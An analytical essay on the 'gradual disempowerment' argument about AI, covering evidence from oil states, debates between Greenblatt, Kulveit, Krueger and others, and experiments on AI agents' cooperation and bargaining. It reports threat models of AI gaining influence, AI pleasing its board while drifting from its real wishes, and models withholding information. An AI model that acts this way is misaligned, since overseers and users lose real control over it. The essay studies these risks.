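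Ross also tested possible explanations for oil's effect. Governments that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, though the influence of taxes faded within two or three years. Government spending, which can buy off discontent, accounted for about 7% of oil's effect, and military spending for about 6%. The link between taxes and representation therefore has some support, but it explains only a small part of the effect.

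Regional specialists disagree about that link too. Jill Crystal found that rulers in Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to the merchant class after the discovery of oil. John Waterbury argued that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

The main objection to Ross's result is that oil states may differ from other countries in lasting ways unrelated to oil. One remedy, known as fixed effects, is to compare each country only with itself over time. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo also looked at changes within countries, using data they had assembled going back to 1800, and concluded that there was no resource curse.

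Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The big oil change*. They found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They attribute this change to governments in developing countries, which took control of their oil industries in the 1970s and began to collect profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

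Ross was defending his own thesis, but the political scientist Ranjit Lall reached the same result. Lall used statistical methods to fill in data missing from Haber and Menaldo's study. With these added, the data no longer supported their conclusion and pointed to a curse that began after nationalisation.

Later work mostly agrees. Ross (2014), in *What have we learned about the resource curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and helps trigger violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries. The effect also seems to work in reverse, since Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, found that governments became more democratic as oil production fell. But *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin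 American dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

This gives Kulveit and colleagues' argument limited support. Oil money seems to help dictators stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships, which is closer to what they fear. But even the richest oil state still needs human soldiers, officials and engineers. Oil removes only part of a government's dependence on its people, so AI could have a larger effect than the history of oil states suggests.

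If Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, oil did little political harm while foreign companies kept the profits, but it became a problem once governments controlled them. By analogy, AI profits would free a government from depending on its citizens only if the government captured a large share of them. Yet most proposals to protect people who lose their wages require the government to capture such a share.

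### How a remedy can move the problem

Kulveit and colleagues expect readers to object that the three systems would keep one another in check. Voters could make governments regulate AI companies, for instance, and governments could restrain harmful media. Kulveit and colleagues first reply that the systems can influence one another for harm as easily as for good. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to sway politicians and public attitudes to smoking, and states have used their control over information to justify seizing property. Companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites, so they can readily influence what people think of AI.

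They also argue that using one system to repair another can shift the burden onto the system doing the repair. Redistribution is their main example. Suppose a government collects $80 billion a year in wage taxes. If a tenth of its workers left the country, it would lose about $8 billion a year, so it has good reason to keep them content. Now suppose AI has replaced the workers, and the government taxes AI companies to pay its citizens $200 billion a year. If a tenth of the citizens left, the government would save $20 billion a year, so it would no longer have this reason to keep them content.

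The figures are invented, but the reversal does not depend on them. The payments would restore people's spending power, but people who used to support the state would now depend on it for their income. They could no longer threaten to withhold taxes or work, and the government could threaten to stop their payments.

Other remedies carry similar risks. A government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content could also use that power to decide which opinions they see. Giving citizens more direct power over the state would help restrain it, but would also make the state more vulnerable if AI had already distorted what citizens believed.

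Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the argument about redistribution. Most no longer work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in. Yet democratic governments are reluctant to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. So explicit control, in this case voting, can protect people whose labour the state does not need. But pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and human officials and soldiers share those concerns. No country has yet run a democracy in which almost everyone is in a pensioner's position.

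To reduce this dependence, Davidson proposes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the state tax AI, give everyone a sum of money and require them to invest it. People could spend only the yearly returns, so they would have a permanent income without needing a new government payment each year.

Owning investments would probably be safer than receiving a yearly benefit. A government can let a benefit lose value by doing nothing, but it would have to take investments away from millions of owners openly. Kulveit objects that the owners would still rely on the state to enforce their property rights, and Davidson answers that owners already do. But someone who loses their savings today can usually still earn a wage, while the same loss could leave them with nothing if AI had replaced nearly all work.

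### Why the systems might not keep one another healthy

After reading the paper, Davidson asked why, if the economy, culture and the state start out fairly good, they would not keep one another that way. If the links between them operate regardless of human values, they should carry good influence as well as bad. For example, well-informed voters elect competent governments, which fund good schools, which produce well-informed voters. The links can amplify a change, but the argument still needs a reason why the change would be for the worse.

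Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires an outside pressure to start the decline, and they find it in incentives that act on all three systems at once. Companies that build AI profit from weaker regulation, states want AI for its economic and military advantages, and some people in close relationships with AI companions are trying to reduce the stigma around those relationships. This pressure is new, which explains why systems that have supported one another until now could start to decline together.

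How far they would decline depends on how strongly each affects the others. Suppose a problem of size 1 in the economy causes a problem of size ½ in the state, which adds ¼ to the problem in the economy, and so on. The total approaches 2, so the links double the original damage. If each round instead caused more damage than the one before, the total would grow without limit. A permanent loss of control requires either runaway growth of this kind or pressure that never stops. The paper gives reasons to expect amplification but doesn't estimate its strength. One critic, Jedlička, alleges that it also leaves out negative feedback, meaning reactions that would counteract the decline.

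The tobacco industry corrupted politics and culture for decades, but doctors, campaigners and courts eventually fought back, and smoking fell sharply in most rich countries. Social systems can therefore correct each other even when the opponent is wealthy. But the correction was slow, and it relied on people who had influence of their own as researchers, jurors, officials and voters. If AI took over most of those roles, a similar campaign would depend on whether the AI systems in them cooperated.

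Davidson tried to build a stronger version of the argument, based on people's wish to justify what they do. Those who gain an advantage by handing decisions to AI may come to believe that this is right, or that the distant future is not their concern. They then buy AI products that confirm these beliefs, and companies stop selling ones that contradict them. Governments racing to deploy AI likewise prefer advice that makes the race look reasonable. In this version, commercial and military competition drives the handover to AI, and cultural change removes the will to resist it. Davidson found the story coherent but still thought cultural change on that scale unlikely.

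## What the critics say existing safety plans leave out

If this account of the economy, culture and the state is right, a safety plan has to explain what would keep all three serving people who no longer contribute much to them. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for this. They suggest ways to slow disempowerment, but admit that they lack "a compelling positive vision" of a society in which AI is highly capable and people still have real influence.

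### Plans that stop at alignment

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested models for misalignment. In August 2025 he discussed the paper with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, using clickbait as one of his examples. People who make short, addictive videos often know that the videos are a poor use of anyone's time, and many viewers regret watching them. But a creator who switches to long educational videos loses views to those who don't. If every creator had an AI that did exactly what its owner asked, the owners would ask for more views and get more effective clickbait. Each AI would be aligned with its owner, but the market would still produce something that few people want.

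Viewers could also use aligned AI to help them stop watching. Duvenaud calls such help the biggest reason for hope, but thinks it is unclear which effect would be stronger in the long run. Some alignment researchers expect people to compete successfully because they accept the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with aligned AI could copy any strategy a rival AI might use.

According to Duvenaud, AI companies' safety commitments cover acute catastrophes but leave out slower harms that build up across a whole society. It is unclear, for instance, what a company should do if everyone starts dating an AI. Duvenaud thinks monitoring such problems is within a company's scope, but fixing them is mostly beyond it. He praised the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people use Anthropic's models for. The limits he sees on the companies' role soften his criticism of them,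 but they also mean that someone else has to do most of the fixing.

Alignment research can make an AI follow its principal, but it does not determine who the principal will be. Duvenaud became interested in gradual disempowerment by asking people at several AI companies what would happen after they built an aligned system, such as how it would come to run a country. A government would probably demand a version that never refused its orders, and the company would end up aligning the system with the government.

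Soon after the paper came out, a commenter in the online discussion of it described a similar experience. The commenter had spent two years asking many people at the major AI companies, including founders, for any details of a good future after AGI. Almost none had thought much about it, and the commenter heard of no plan beyond solving alignment and avoiding an arms race. The closest thing to one was a checklist by Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, of what success in AI safety would involve. The commenter liked it but found that it barely covered power, the state and the role of people after AGI.

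This is one person's memory of private conversations, and the companies may have had plans they didn't share. But a sceptic of the paper, replying in the same discussion, agreed that the companies had no real plans of this kind. The sceptic doubted that such plans would be much use, because forecasts about the world after AGI are hard to make and check. That is a good reason to leave out the details but a weaker reason to leave out the subject altogether, particularly for anyone who puts alignment first because they expect everything to go well afterwards.

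### Why a good destination is hard to describe

Wiblin listed several problems that a good future would have to avoid all at once. People might lose control early, or they might keep it and mistreat AI systems that can suffer. They might lock in today's values and be unable to correct their mistakes. Rival groups might fight over resources. Even in peacetime, a group that kept growing faster than the others would eventually dominate them.

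The last condition is stricter than it sounds. If a group starts with 1% of the world's wealth, and its wealth grows by 1% a year relative to everyone else's, it will own half of all wealth after about 460 years. Preventing this would take an authority strong enough to restrain any group for centuries, and that authority could itself lock in bad values. Duvenaud suspects that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, which he also finds frightening.

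In the summer of 2025 Duvenaud helped organise a conference called "Post-AGI civilizational equilibria: Are there any good ones?" He found no convincing answer, but thought he had seen the beginnings of a field. One exchange concerned an argument by MacInnes and colleagues that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". If a harsher form of government wins wars, for example, neighbouring states have to copy it or lose. Another researcher responded with a model in which only two rival powers exist, and they could settle into a stable balance while still spending heavily on their citizens' welfare. The model makes a vague hope specific enough to test and dispute, though it does not show that the real world would reach such a balance.

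### How each field passes the problem on

Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, tries to explain why so few people work on gradual disempowerment. In a shell game, a swindler moves a pea between three cups so that it is never under the one you pick. Kulveit thinks experts do something similar with the hard part of the problem, usually without meaning to, because each relies on a system that somebody else studies. An economist asked how people will live without wages may answer that governments will redistribute income. A political scientist asked why governments would bother may answer that voters will insist on it. A media scholar asked what voters will believe may assume that people will pay for honest information, which requires them to have money.

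Relying on other institutions can be reasonable, as when courts rely on the police and the police rely on taxpayers. It becomes a mistake if the same pressure weakens all the institutions together, as Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do. The idea of the shell game is therefore useful for checking any proposed solution, because it leads us to ask what will keep the rescuing institution working for people.

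Kulveit uses the word "flinch" for when someone starts to follow the argument and then turns to a more familiar topic. He mocks forecasters who promise specific wonders, such as the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and then add that "we will need to have some conversation" about the human economy becoming obsolete. Incentives make the flinching worse, because many people in AI safety have built careers and won funding on other ideas about the danger, and a project that spans several disciplines is hard to pitch to funders. Kulveit guesses that fewer than ten economists take the problem seriously.

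Several readers rejected this diagnosis. One stopped after the executive summary because the scenario seemed unlikely, and expected faster AI progress and more concentrated power. Another, who knew the authors and much of the related work, spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and still found it easy to misread. A third said that people knowingly prefer more concrete threats that they can start working on immediately. This reader wanted a detailed story of how the whole process might unfold, like those that alignment pessimists eventually supplied for takeover.

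These are ordinary reasons to ignore an argument, and they probably explain more than flinching does. The request for detail is also fair, because critics of safety plans need a detailed account of how disempowerment could happen as much as the planners do. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he and his co-authors were working with a researcher, Gideon Futerman, to explain how people could keep the ability to shut down or modify their AI and still end up with institutions that no longer served them.

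### Earlier warnings

The worry predates the paper. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a class of existential risks he called "whimpers", including one in which evolution slowly erodes humanity's potential or even its core values. He thought this could take a long time, but warned that choices made soon might make it inevitable. He left open what would drive the process in practice. Kulveit and colleagues propose a specific cause, society's declining need for people, and trace its start to decisions that employers and governments are making now.

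In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that people would lose control suddenly and described two slower dangers. Machine learning works well for goals people can measure, so society might drift towards those goals and away from the things people care about. For instance, a police force might cut reported crime by making crimes harder to report. Training might also produce systems that try to expand their own influence, and these could come to dominate and then cause sudden breakdowns.

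Christiano was describing what might happen if alignment research fell short. Kulveit and colleagues adopt his worry about bad targets but apply it to institutions, so the drift can continue "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". Their argument also doesn't require AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell came closest to the 2025 argument in their 2023 survey of large-scale risks from AI. They describe a "production web" that forms as companies compete on speed:

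1. Companies automate their internal work, because a firm that decides in seconds beats one that has to wait for a meeting.
2. Automated companies then prefer to deal with one another, since a supplier run by people takes too long to answer.
3. People cannot agree on when to slow this down, or by how much.
4. The automated companies eventually supply one another with everything they need. They no longer depend on people as workers or as customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect them.
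5. In the end, their activities become harmful to people.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) say that Critch and Russell's "production web" risk matches their own, and what they add mostly concerns culture and the state. Critch and Russell wrote that regulatory foresight and coordination would be key to preventing a production web. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the competition driving such a web would also weaken the governments that had to regulate it and the public opinion that might push them to act.

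In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, published in 2024, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economic and political structures. Society becomes less resilient until an event it might once have survived triggers an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment requires no such event, and the economy could be running smoothly when people lost their last influence over it. This difference matters for planning because backup systems and emergency reserves would help against a collapse but would do little for people in a sturdy economy that did not need them.

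### Incomplete plans or the wrong target

The critics make two charges. The weaker is that existing plans are incomplete because, although preventing takeover is necessary, somebody also has to work out how people would keep their influence afterwards. The stronger is that the plans address the wrong problem, because the greater danger lies in institutions and alignment research does little to reduce it.

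Duvenaud holds the weaker version. He told 80,000 Hours that ordinary research on loss of control is still "massively underinvested in". He thinks work on aligning civilisation is even more neglected relative to its importance, though progress there is much harder. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people gradually lose some of their influence, and then alignment fails or somebody seizes power quickly.

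Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80%, but he defines doom broadly, as the loss of almost everything he values. This definition includes a future in which more competitive beings replace humanity and do well for themselves. If he counted such a future as good, his estimate would fall to 5 or 10%.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also takes the weaker view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He treats gradual disempowerment as a major problem that would remain in worlds that survived the faster threats, and he knows of no good solution. The LessWrong page for the piece includes the same idea in a sentence that describes current technical plans as "necessary but not sufficient". 80,000 Hours is more tentative in its profile of the problem. It recommends further research but is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are.

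Critch is closer to the stronger version of the charge. In a 2024 essay explaining his move into AI for health care, he gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI after it was developed and die out as a result, through pollution, resource depletion, war or a combination of these. This was on top of the risk he assigned to other causes, so gradual loss of control makes up at least half of his total. In most of these cases, he expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. Such precise dates are hard to justify, but the essay shows that someone who accepts the stronger charge might leave conventional safety research for another industry.

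In the summary of their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues say only that aligning individual AI systems is not sufficient. Later in the paper, they suggest that keeping societal systems aligned "may be a bigger challenge" than stopping AI from pursuing overtly harmful goals, and they write of "merely(!)" aligning a single powerful system. Kulveit's own essay leans further in this direction, calling for different expertise and approaches from those that many safety researchers have spent years developing.

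In the online discussion of the paper, one of its authors supported the stronger charge by arguing that the institutions that develop and deploy most AI, such as companies and states, serve people less faithfully than they appear to. An AI aligned with such an institution would help it pursue its own interests more effectively. On this view, successful alignment research could speed up disempowerment by making AI reliable enough to replace the people an institution still depends on.

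The weaker charge is hard to dispute, but the stronger one needs more evidence. If aligned AI would warn people about the danger and help them act in time, alignment research would be the best protection against both gradual disempowerment and takeover.

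## Whether aligned AI would prevent it

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks aligned AI would mostly prevent gradual disempowerment. He made the case in an online discussion after the paper's release in early 2025, and several of the paper's authors replied. He assumes that developers have solved single-single alignment, so that one AI system reliably does what one person or principal wants. He also assumes that aligned AI is not much slower or more expensive than misaligned AI, since competition might otherwise favour the misaligned kind.

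### Asking an AI what will happen

Suppose a company's directors are deciding whether to let AI run the whole company. Each asks an AI that works for them what will happen, and if it predicts that they will lose control, they choose a different arrangement. The directors don't have to understand gradual disempowerment, because the AI can warn them about it. They don't have to be public-spirited either, because shareholders, board members and politicians all want to keep the power they have. Greenblatt expects this self-interest to keep at least some people in power without any agreement between companies or countries.

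Greenblatt's argument allows people to hand most decisions to AI. In fact, he thinks someone with a capable and truly aligned AI would do better to let it make every decision than to ask it for advice. He is concerned with who ultimately gets to spend the profits. Many people already live this way on a small scale. A pensioner may not know which shares her fund holds, but she still receives her money every month.

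Some organisations might still drift from their purpose. Greenblatt expects other people's AI advisers to notice this, and courts or other institutions to step in. If a few organisations kept their resources anyway, they would probably hold only part of the world's wealth.

Keeping people alive would not cost much either. Greenblatt puts the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of the world's output, and that share would shrink as the economy grew. Another participant objected that people need more than food, and that living as comfortably as today takes roughly all of today's output. But if output grew a hundredfold, today's standard of living would cost about 1% of it. The danger would come earlier, when AI could already make more profitable use of land and energy but the economy had not yet grown much.

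Greenblatt disagrees with the paper about whether humanity as a whole could lose control after solving single-single alignment, but he does not predict that everyone will do well. He worries that a few people could use AI to seize power, and that many people could die in conflicts. In his May 2025 post, *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, he doubts that job loss would cause mass deaths and proposes more targeted measures than the usual ones.

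### Copying a rival's strategy

Greenblatt's reply builds on an idea from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). If people with aligned AI can copy a misaligned AI's strategy for gaining long-term influence, they should gain about as much from the same resources. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in the board game Hex cannot have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, because an extra piece never hurts the player who owns it.

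On this assumption, people who control 99% of the world's resources should keep about 99% of the influence. But people also want things other than influence, and Christiano worked out roughly what that would cost them. Suppose a misaligned AI with 1% of all resources spends everything on future influence, while people spend only a tenth of their 99%, or 9.9%. The AI's share of influence is then

1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%.

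People lose about eight percentage points of influence but keep 91%. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss, because the resources each side has set aside can then grow at the same rate. The majority might even regain some of that influence by taxing savers.

People can keep a lasting share of wealth if they set a tenth aside at the start and let it grow, but their share shrinks if they spend nine tenths of their income every year. Suppose all wealth earns 10% a year, the AI reinvests everything and people reinvest a tenth. The AI's wealth then grows by 10% a year and people's by only 1%, so an AI that starts with a hundredth of people's wealth catches up after about 54 years and then pulls ahead. To hold their share, people have to match the AI's saving rate or tax the AI. Christiano expects the necessary sacrifice to be very small, even over very long periods. In a rich enough economy,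 people could live well on a tiny part of their income and reinvest the rest.

A commenter on the 2025 paper applied the same reasoning to people who ignore good advice from their AI. If only 1% of people properly listened, human influence over the future might fall a hundredfold. Humanity would still avoid total disempowerment, because the listeners would keep their influence even if the other 99% lost theirs.

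Copying a strategy is also harder if you can't understand it. One of Christiano's readers pointed out that an AI that respects its user's wishes from moment to moment may have to give up a plan the user can't follow. A misaligned rival could pursue the same plan because it doesn't have to satisfy a user.

### An earlier round of the argument

Greenblatt linked to 2021 comments in which Christiano and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy responded to an essay by Andrew Critch about the production web of automated companies.

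Kosoy thought the AI systems in Critch's story were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they failed their own users and owners. Kosoy accepted that AI systems serving different people might reach an outcome worse for all of them, but argued that people could ask a well-aligned AI to design more cooperative successors. The AI would also have its own reason to do so if there was even a small chance that its rivals were doing the same.

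Christiano asked how shareholders could lose out if all of a company's AI systems were trying to benefit them. Such a company could automate as fully and trade as quickly as any other, then pay its owners the profits. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as to build factories.

Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive that regularly consults its board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to consult it less often, even though the AI may warn that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down, but the boards fail to agree on it. Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its board content while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment.

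Critch also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. He multiplied 0.9999 by itself a million times, which gives practically zero. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted and the losses compounded, almost nothing would remain after a million decisions. But this assumes nobody corrects the errors along the way. If the board corrected all the errors after each thousand decisions, the loss would never exceed about 10%. So a lot depends on whether people would still have the time and means to make corrections.

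### Whose AI it would be

Kulveit answers that most AI will serve companies and states, and doubts that any developer is seriously trying to align AI with individual people. Kulveit also thinks that even the most powerful people control less than Greenblatt assumes. A chief executive or prime minister gets money and status for serving an institution, and may sincerely come to want whatever the institution needs.

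Kulveit imagines someone asking a wise and harmless AI about gradual disempowerment. The AI agrees that this is a problem and that fixing it would take massive government reform. But it can't explain how to bring this about, because that might be illegal and other AI systems, aligned with the government, are watching it, so it offers mental health advice instead.

Greenblatt concedes that aligning every AI with the mission of some organisation would be dangerous, but he thinks the people in charge are too shrewd to do this. A founder who let AI run a company to serve the company's mission statement, with no duty to the founder, would be giving away power for nothing. Greenblatt accepts that institutions may delude many people, but he finds it implausible that they would delude their own leaders before those leaders thought to ask an AI for advice.

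This is a good answer for people who lead organisations, but a much weaker one for the person in Kulveit's example, who runs no organisation and depends on an AI that a company built under the state's rules.

A loyal AI might also be weaker than the ones it faced. One participant imagined being represented by GPT-4 while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a stronger model, and expected GPT-4 to end up believing whatever the government wanted.

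Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a mild version of this mismatch. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each got an AI agent with a $100 budget to trade their belongings. The agents made every deal without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and in two of them it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

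Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. The two models once sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer, Opus for $65 and Haiku for $38. The employees did not notice the difference, rating Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

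The sums were small and everyone worked for the same company, but the result still counts against Greenblatt's argument. People who can't tell that their representative is losing have no reason to replace it, and the representative can warn them only if it notices that it is losing.

Better models alone may not prevent gradual disempowerment. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply-chain bargaining in which each side had private information. More capable models created more value, but how the two sides divided it depended heavily on which company had made each model.

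### Competition and speed

David Krueger, another of the paper's authors, thinks anyone who stopped to ask for advice would lose out to competitors, much as slow companies do in Critch's production web. Leaders who reject an arrangement because it would disempower humanity would lose power to leaders who accept it.

In a simple model Krueger offered, two teams, each made up of people and AI, compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same order, but adds that its people must stay in charge. Krueger expects team A to survive, with its people no longer in power.

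Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and he doubted that team B's condition would put it at much of a disadvantage. Team B's AI could seek power in exactly the same way as team A's, while letting people decide how the resources are eventually used and using a tiny fraction of them to keep people alive. If team B were equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, it would win almost half the time.

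He also considered what would happen if developers had not yet solved alignment. Suppose team B stops for a month to work on safety, and this gives it a 50% chance of success. It now has to start more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time, so its chance of winning with its people in charge is

1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

That is a third of its original chance. Greenblatt accepts that this is a serious loss, but he would blame it on misaligned AI and a rival that didn't care about control, which is a different problem from gradual disempowerment.

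The underlying disagreement may be whether safety is a one-time expense or a continuing one. Krueger expects it to continue, because trusting even a perfectly aligned AI would be irresponsible without strong evidence that it was aligned, and such evidence is expensive to get. Companies that skipped the checks would get ahead.

Krueger also gave an example in which honest advice does not help. An aligned AI tells its user that it can build a successor that will win the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. A user who faces defeat may well accept. If the user made the same choice seven times, the chance that all seven successors were aligned would be about 48% (0.9^7).

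This is the best of Krueger's replies, because the first AI does nothing wrong and the user understands the risk. But the danger comes from a misaligned successor, so alignment research would remain valuable. If research made the checks easy and raised the chance that each AI was aligned from 90% to 99.9%, the chance that all seven were aligned would be above 99%.

### Whether cleverer representatives would cooperate better

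David Duvenaud suggested that even if everyone had a faithful AI representative, the representatives might still fail to solve collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each party has a reason to hold back. He was not certain of this, and thought it depends on whether these problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

His example is an arms race between several small states, each with a superhuman AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make threats they could not take back, to force the other side to give way. States with less sophisticated diplomats might refuse a complicated agreement for fear that it would eventually leave them powerless.

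Duvenaud also compared people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a growing city. Some of the monkeys have devoted human representatives, but those representatives can't earn as much as humans who work for themselves. The government and private companies bid up the price of the land, and eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell and then spend what they have on rent.

Greenblatt allowed from the start that problems requiring coordination might be an exception to his argument. He accepts that everyone could, in principle, seek power in ways that left everyone with almost nothing. But he sees no plausible account of how this would happen once AI is aligned, and he does not think the paper gives one.

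A participant in the 2021 discussion was more optimistic about coordination. A handful of governments could force AI companies to slow down, and aligned advisers would tell their leaders that they would otherwise die along with everyone else. The participant compared this to avoiding nuclear war, where only a few parties have to agree and all of them face destruction if they don't. Gradual disempowerment might not produce such a clear warning. Losing a little influence each year is more like climate change, on which governments have done too little despite decades of detailed scientific warnings.

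Experiments offer some evidence on Duvenaud's question. *CoopEval* (2026) tested language models in four social dilemmas, games that reward selfish choices even though everyone would do better by cooperating. Without any help, modern models nearly always made the selfish choice. When the population adapted over time, more cooperative agents such as GPT-4o died out and everyone's payoffs fell. The project also tested four remedies: repeated play, reputations, contracts and mediators. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), contracts and mediators worked best.

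Models differ much more from one another when they play repeatedly. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play once.

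Which company developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Within some families, larger models cooperated more. Anthropic's smallest models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger ones about 70%. Newer models did not always cooperate more. Across generations, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. Some cooperation was conditional. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time for nine rounds but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

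Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the conflict of interest. Ten copies of a model needed each other's information to finish their tasks. They lost nothing by sharing it, and all were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% of the tasks that perfect play would have completed, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. When software answered all requests for information automatically, o3 reached 95%, so its low score was mostly due to copies not sharing what they knew. Across eight models, general ability did not predict performance. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information.

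These models failed to follow a clear instruction, so they were not aligned in Greenblatt's sense. The experiment shows how far some 2025 models were from meeting his assumption, but not what would happen if models met it.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents adjust to the stakes. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120, all of them lose their savings with probability p. A player who gives a fair share of 20 keeps 20 when the group succeeds. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. Reaching the target therefore leaves the group better off than giving nothing only if p is above one half.

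Four of the five models contributed roughly the fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four also contributed when there was no risk. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which choice paid better, but their contributions hardly changed. This is a problem for a plan that relies on asking AI what will happen, because a model may answer correctly and then act differently on its user's behalf.

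Huynh and colleagues also simulated competition in which higher-earning models spread. In a population of six agents, the model that contributed least did best, and groups succeeded less often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly the fair share did best when the risk was moderate or high. Competition does not always reward those who contribute less, so Krueger's contest between two teams may be a poor guide to a world with many teams.

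All of these agents were far less capable than the diplomats Duvenaud has in mind. So far, though, greater intelligence has not reliably made AI agents more cooperative, but training, incentives and contracts have had a large effect on how well they cooperate. That fits Kosoy's hope that aligned AI could help design better forms of cooperation. But contracts need someone to enforce them, and states in an arms race have no court that can compel them to disarm.

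### Advice for people who do not want it

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, was torn about Greenblatt's argument. He partly agreed that people don't want bad things to happen, so they will ask an AI how to avoid them. But he also suspected that an AI built to satisfy people's preferences cannot supply wisdom they lack. Someone may prefer to avoid conflict, protect a cherished belief or not think too hard about the future, and an AI that respects those wishes is doing what its user wants, even if the user ends up miserable or dead.

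Preferences can also conflict. If a choice has one good consequence and one bad one, an AI can change what its user wants by drawing attention to either one. Developers could train AI to give more weight to wishes that people would still endorse after careful thought. But Byrnes pointed out that such an AI would change its users by design, so it would be harder to say that they were in control. The people deciding whether to build it might also not be wise enough to want it.

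Greenblatt's argument requires only that some people listen to AI advice, and he expects the most powerful people to be especially interested in keeping their power. But people can also listen too readily. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains control as its answers lead the user to stop second-guessing it. A developer who checks before release that no single answer can do much harm would miss this danger, because the user's trust changes after release.

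### What "aligned" means

Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit and colleagues mean AI that carries out its designers' intentions. When Robert Wiblin introduced Duvenaud on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described AI that follows the instructions and goals of the group operating it. Greenblatt means AI that serves particular people and advises them honestly. Another participant in the discussion compared properly corrigible AI, which accepts correction, to a prosthetic leg, because it would extend what its user can do without having aims of its own.

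Even AI that cares about human welfare might not preserve human influence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with a correctly specified welfare goal could rationally leave people with formal authority but no real power, even without competition from other AI systems. Human intervention can get in the way of almost any goal, including making people better off. If the AI's goal counts only welfare, people's loss of authority matters very little to it.

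| What the aligned AI does | Could people still lose their influence? |
|---|---|
| Carries out its designers' intentions | Yes, if the designers build it to replace people |
| Follows the company or state that operates it | Yes, if that institution no longer needs people |
| Serves one person and advises them honestly | Some people would probably keep power, but many might not |
| Extends its user's abilities and has no aims of its own | As above, and users could still make unwise choices |
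| Satisfies its user's immediate wishes | Yes, if users prefer not to think about the long term |
| Protects its user from outcomes they would deeply regret | Less likely, unless rival users fail to cooperate |
| Maximises human welfare | Yes, though they might live comfortably |

The demanding definitions make Greenblatt's conclusion easier to defend but harder to test. If any outcome that people regret counts as proof of misalignment, aligned AI prevents gradual disempowerment by definition, and the remaining question is whether anyone will build it. Companies have a clear commercial reason to build AI that obeys the business paying for it, but less reason to build AI that tells that business's employees how to keep their influence.

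Greenblatt gives good reasons to expect that some people would remain in power if single-single alignment were easy to achieve, but people who own little and don't run any institutions have much less reason to expect to be among them.

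## Whether power would pass to AI or to a few people

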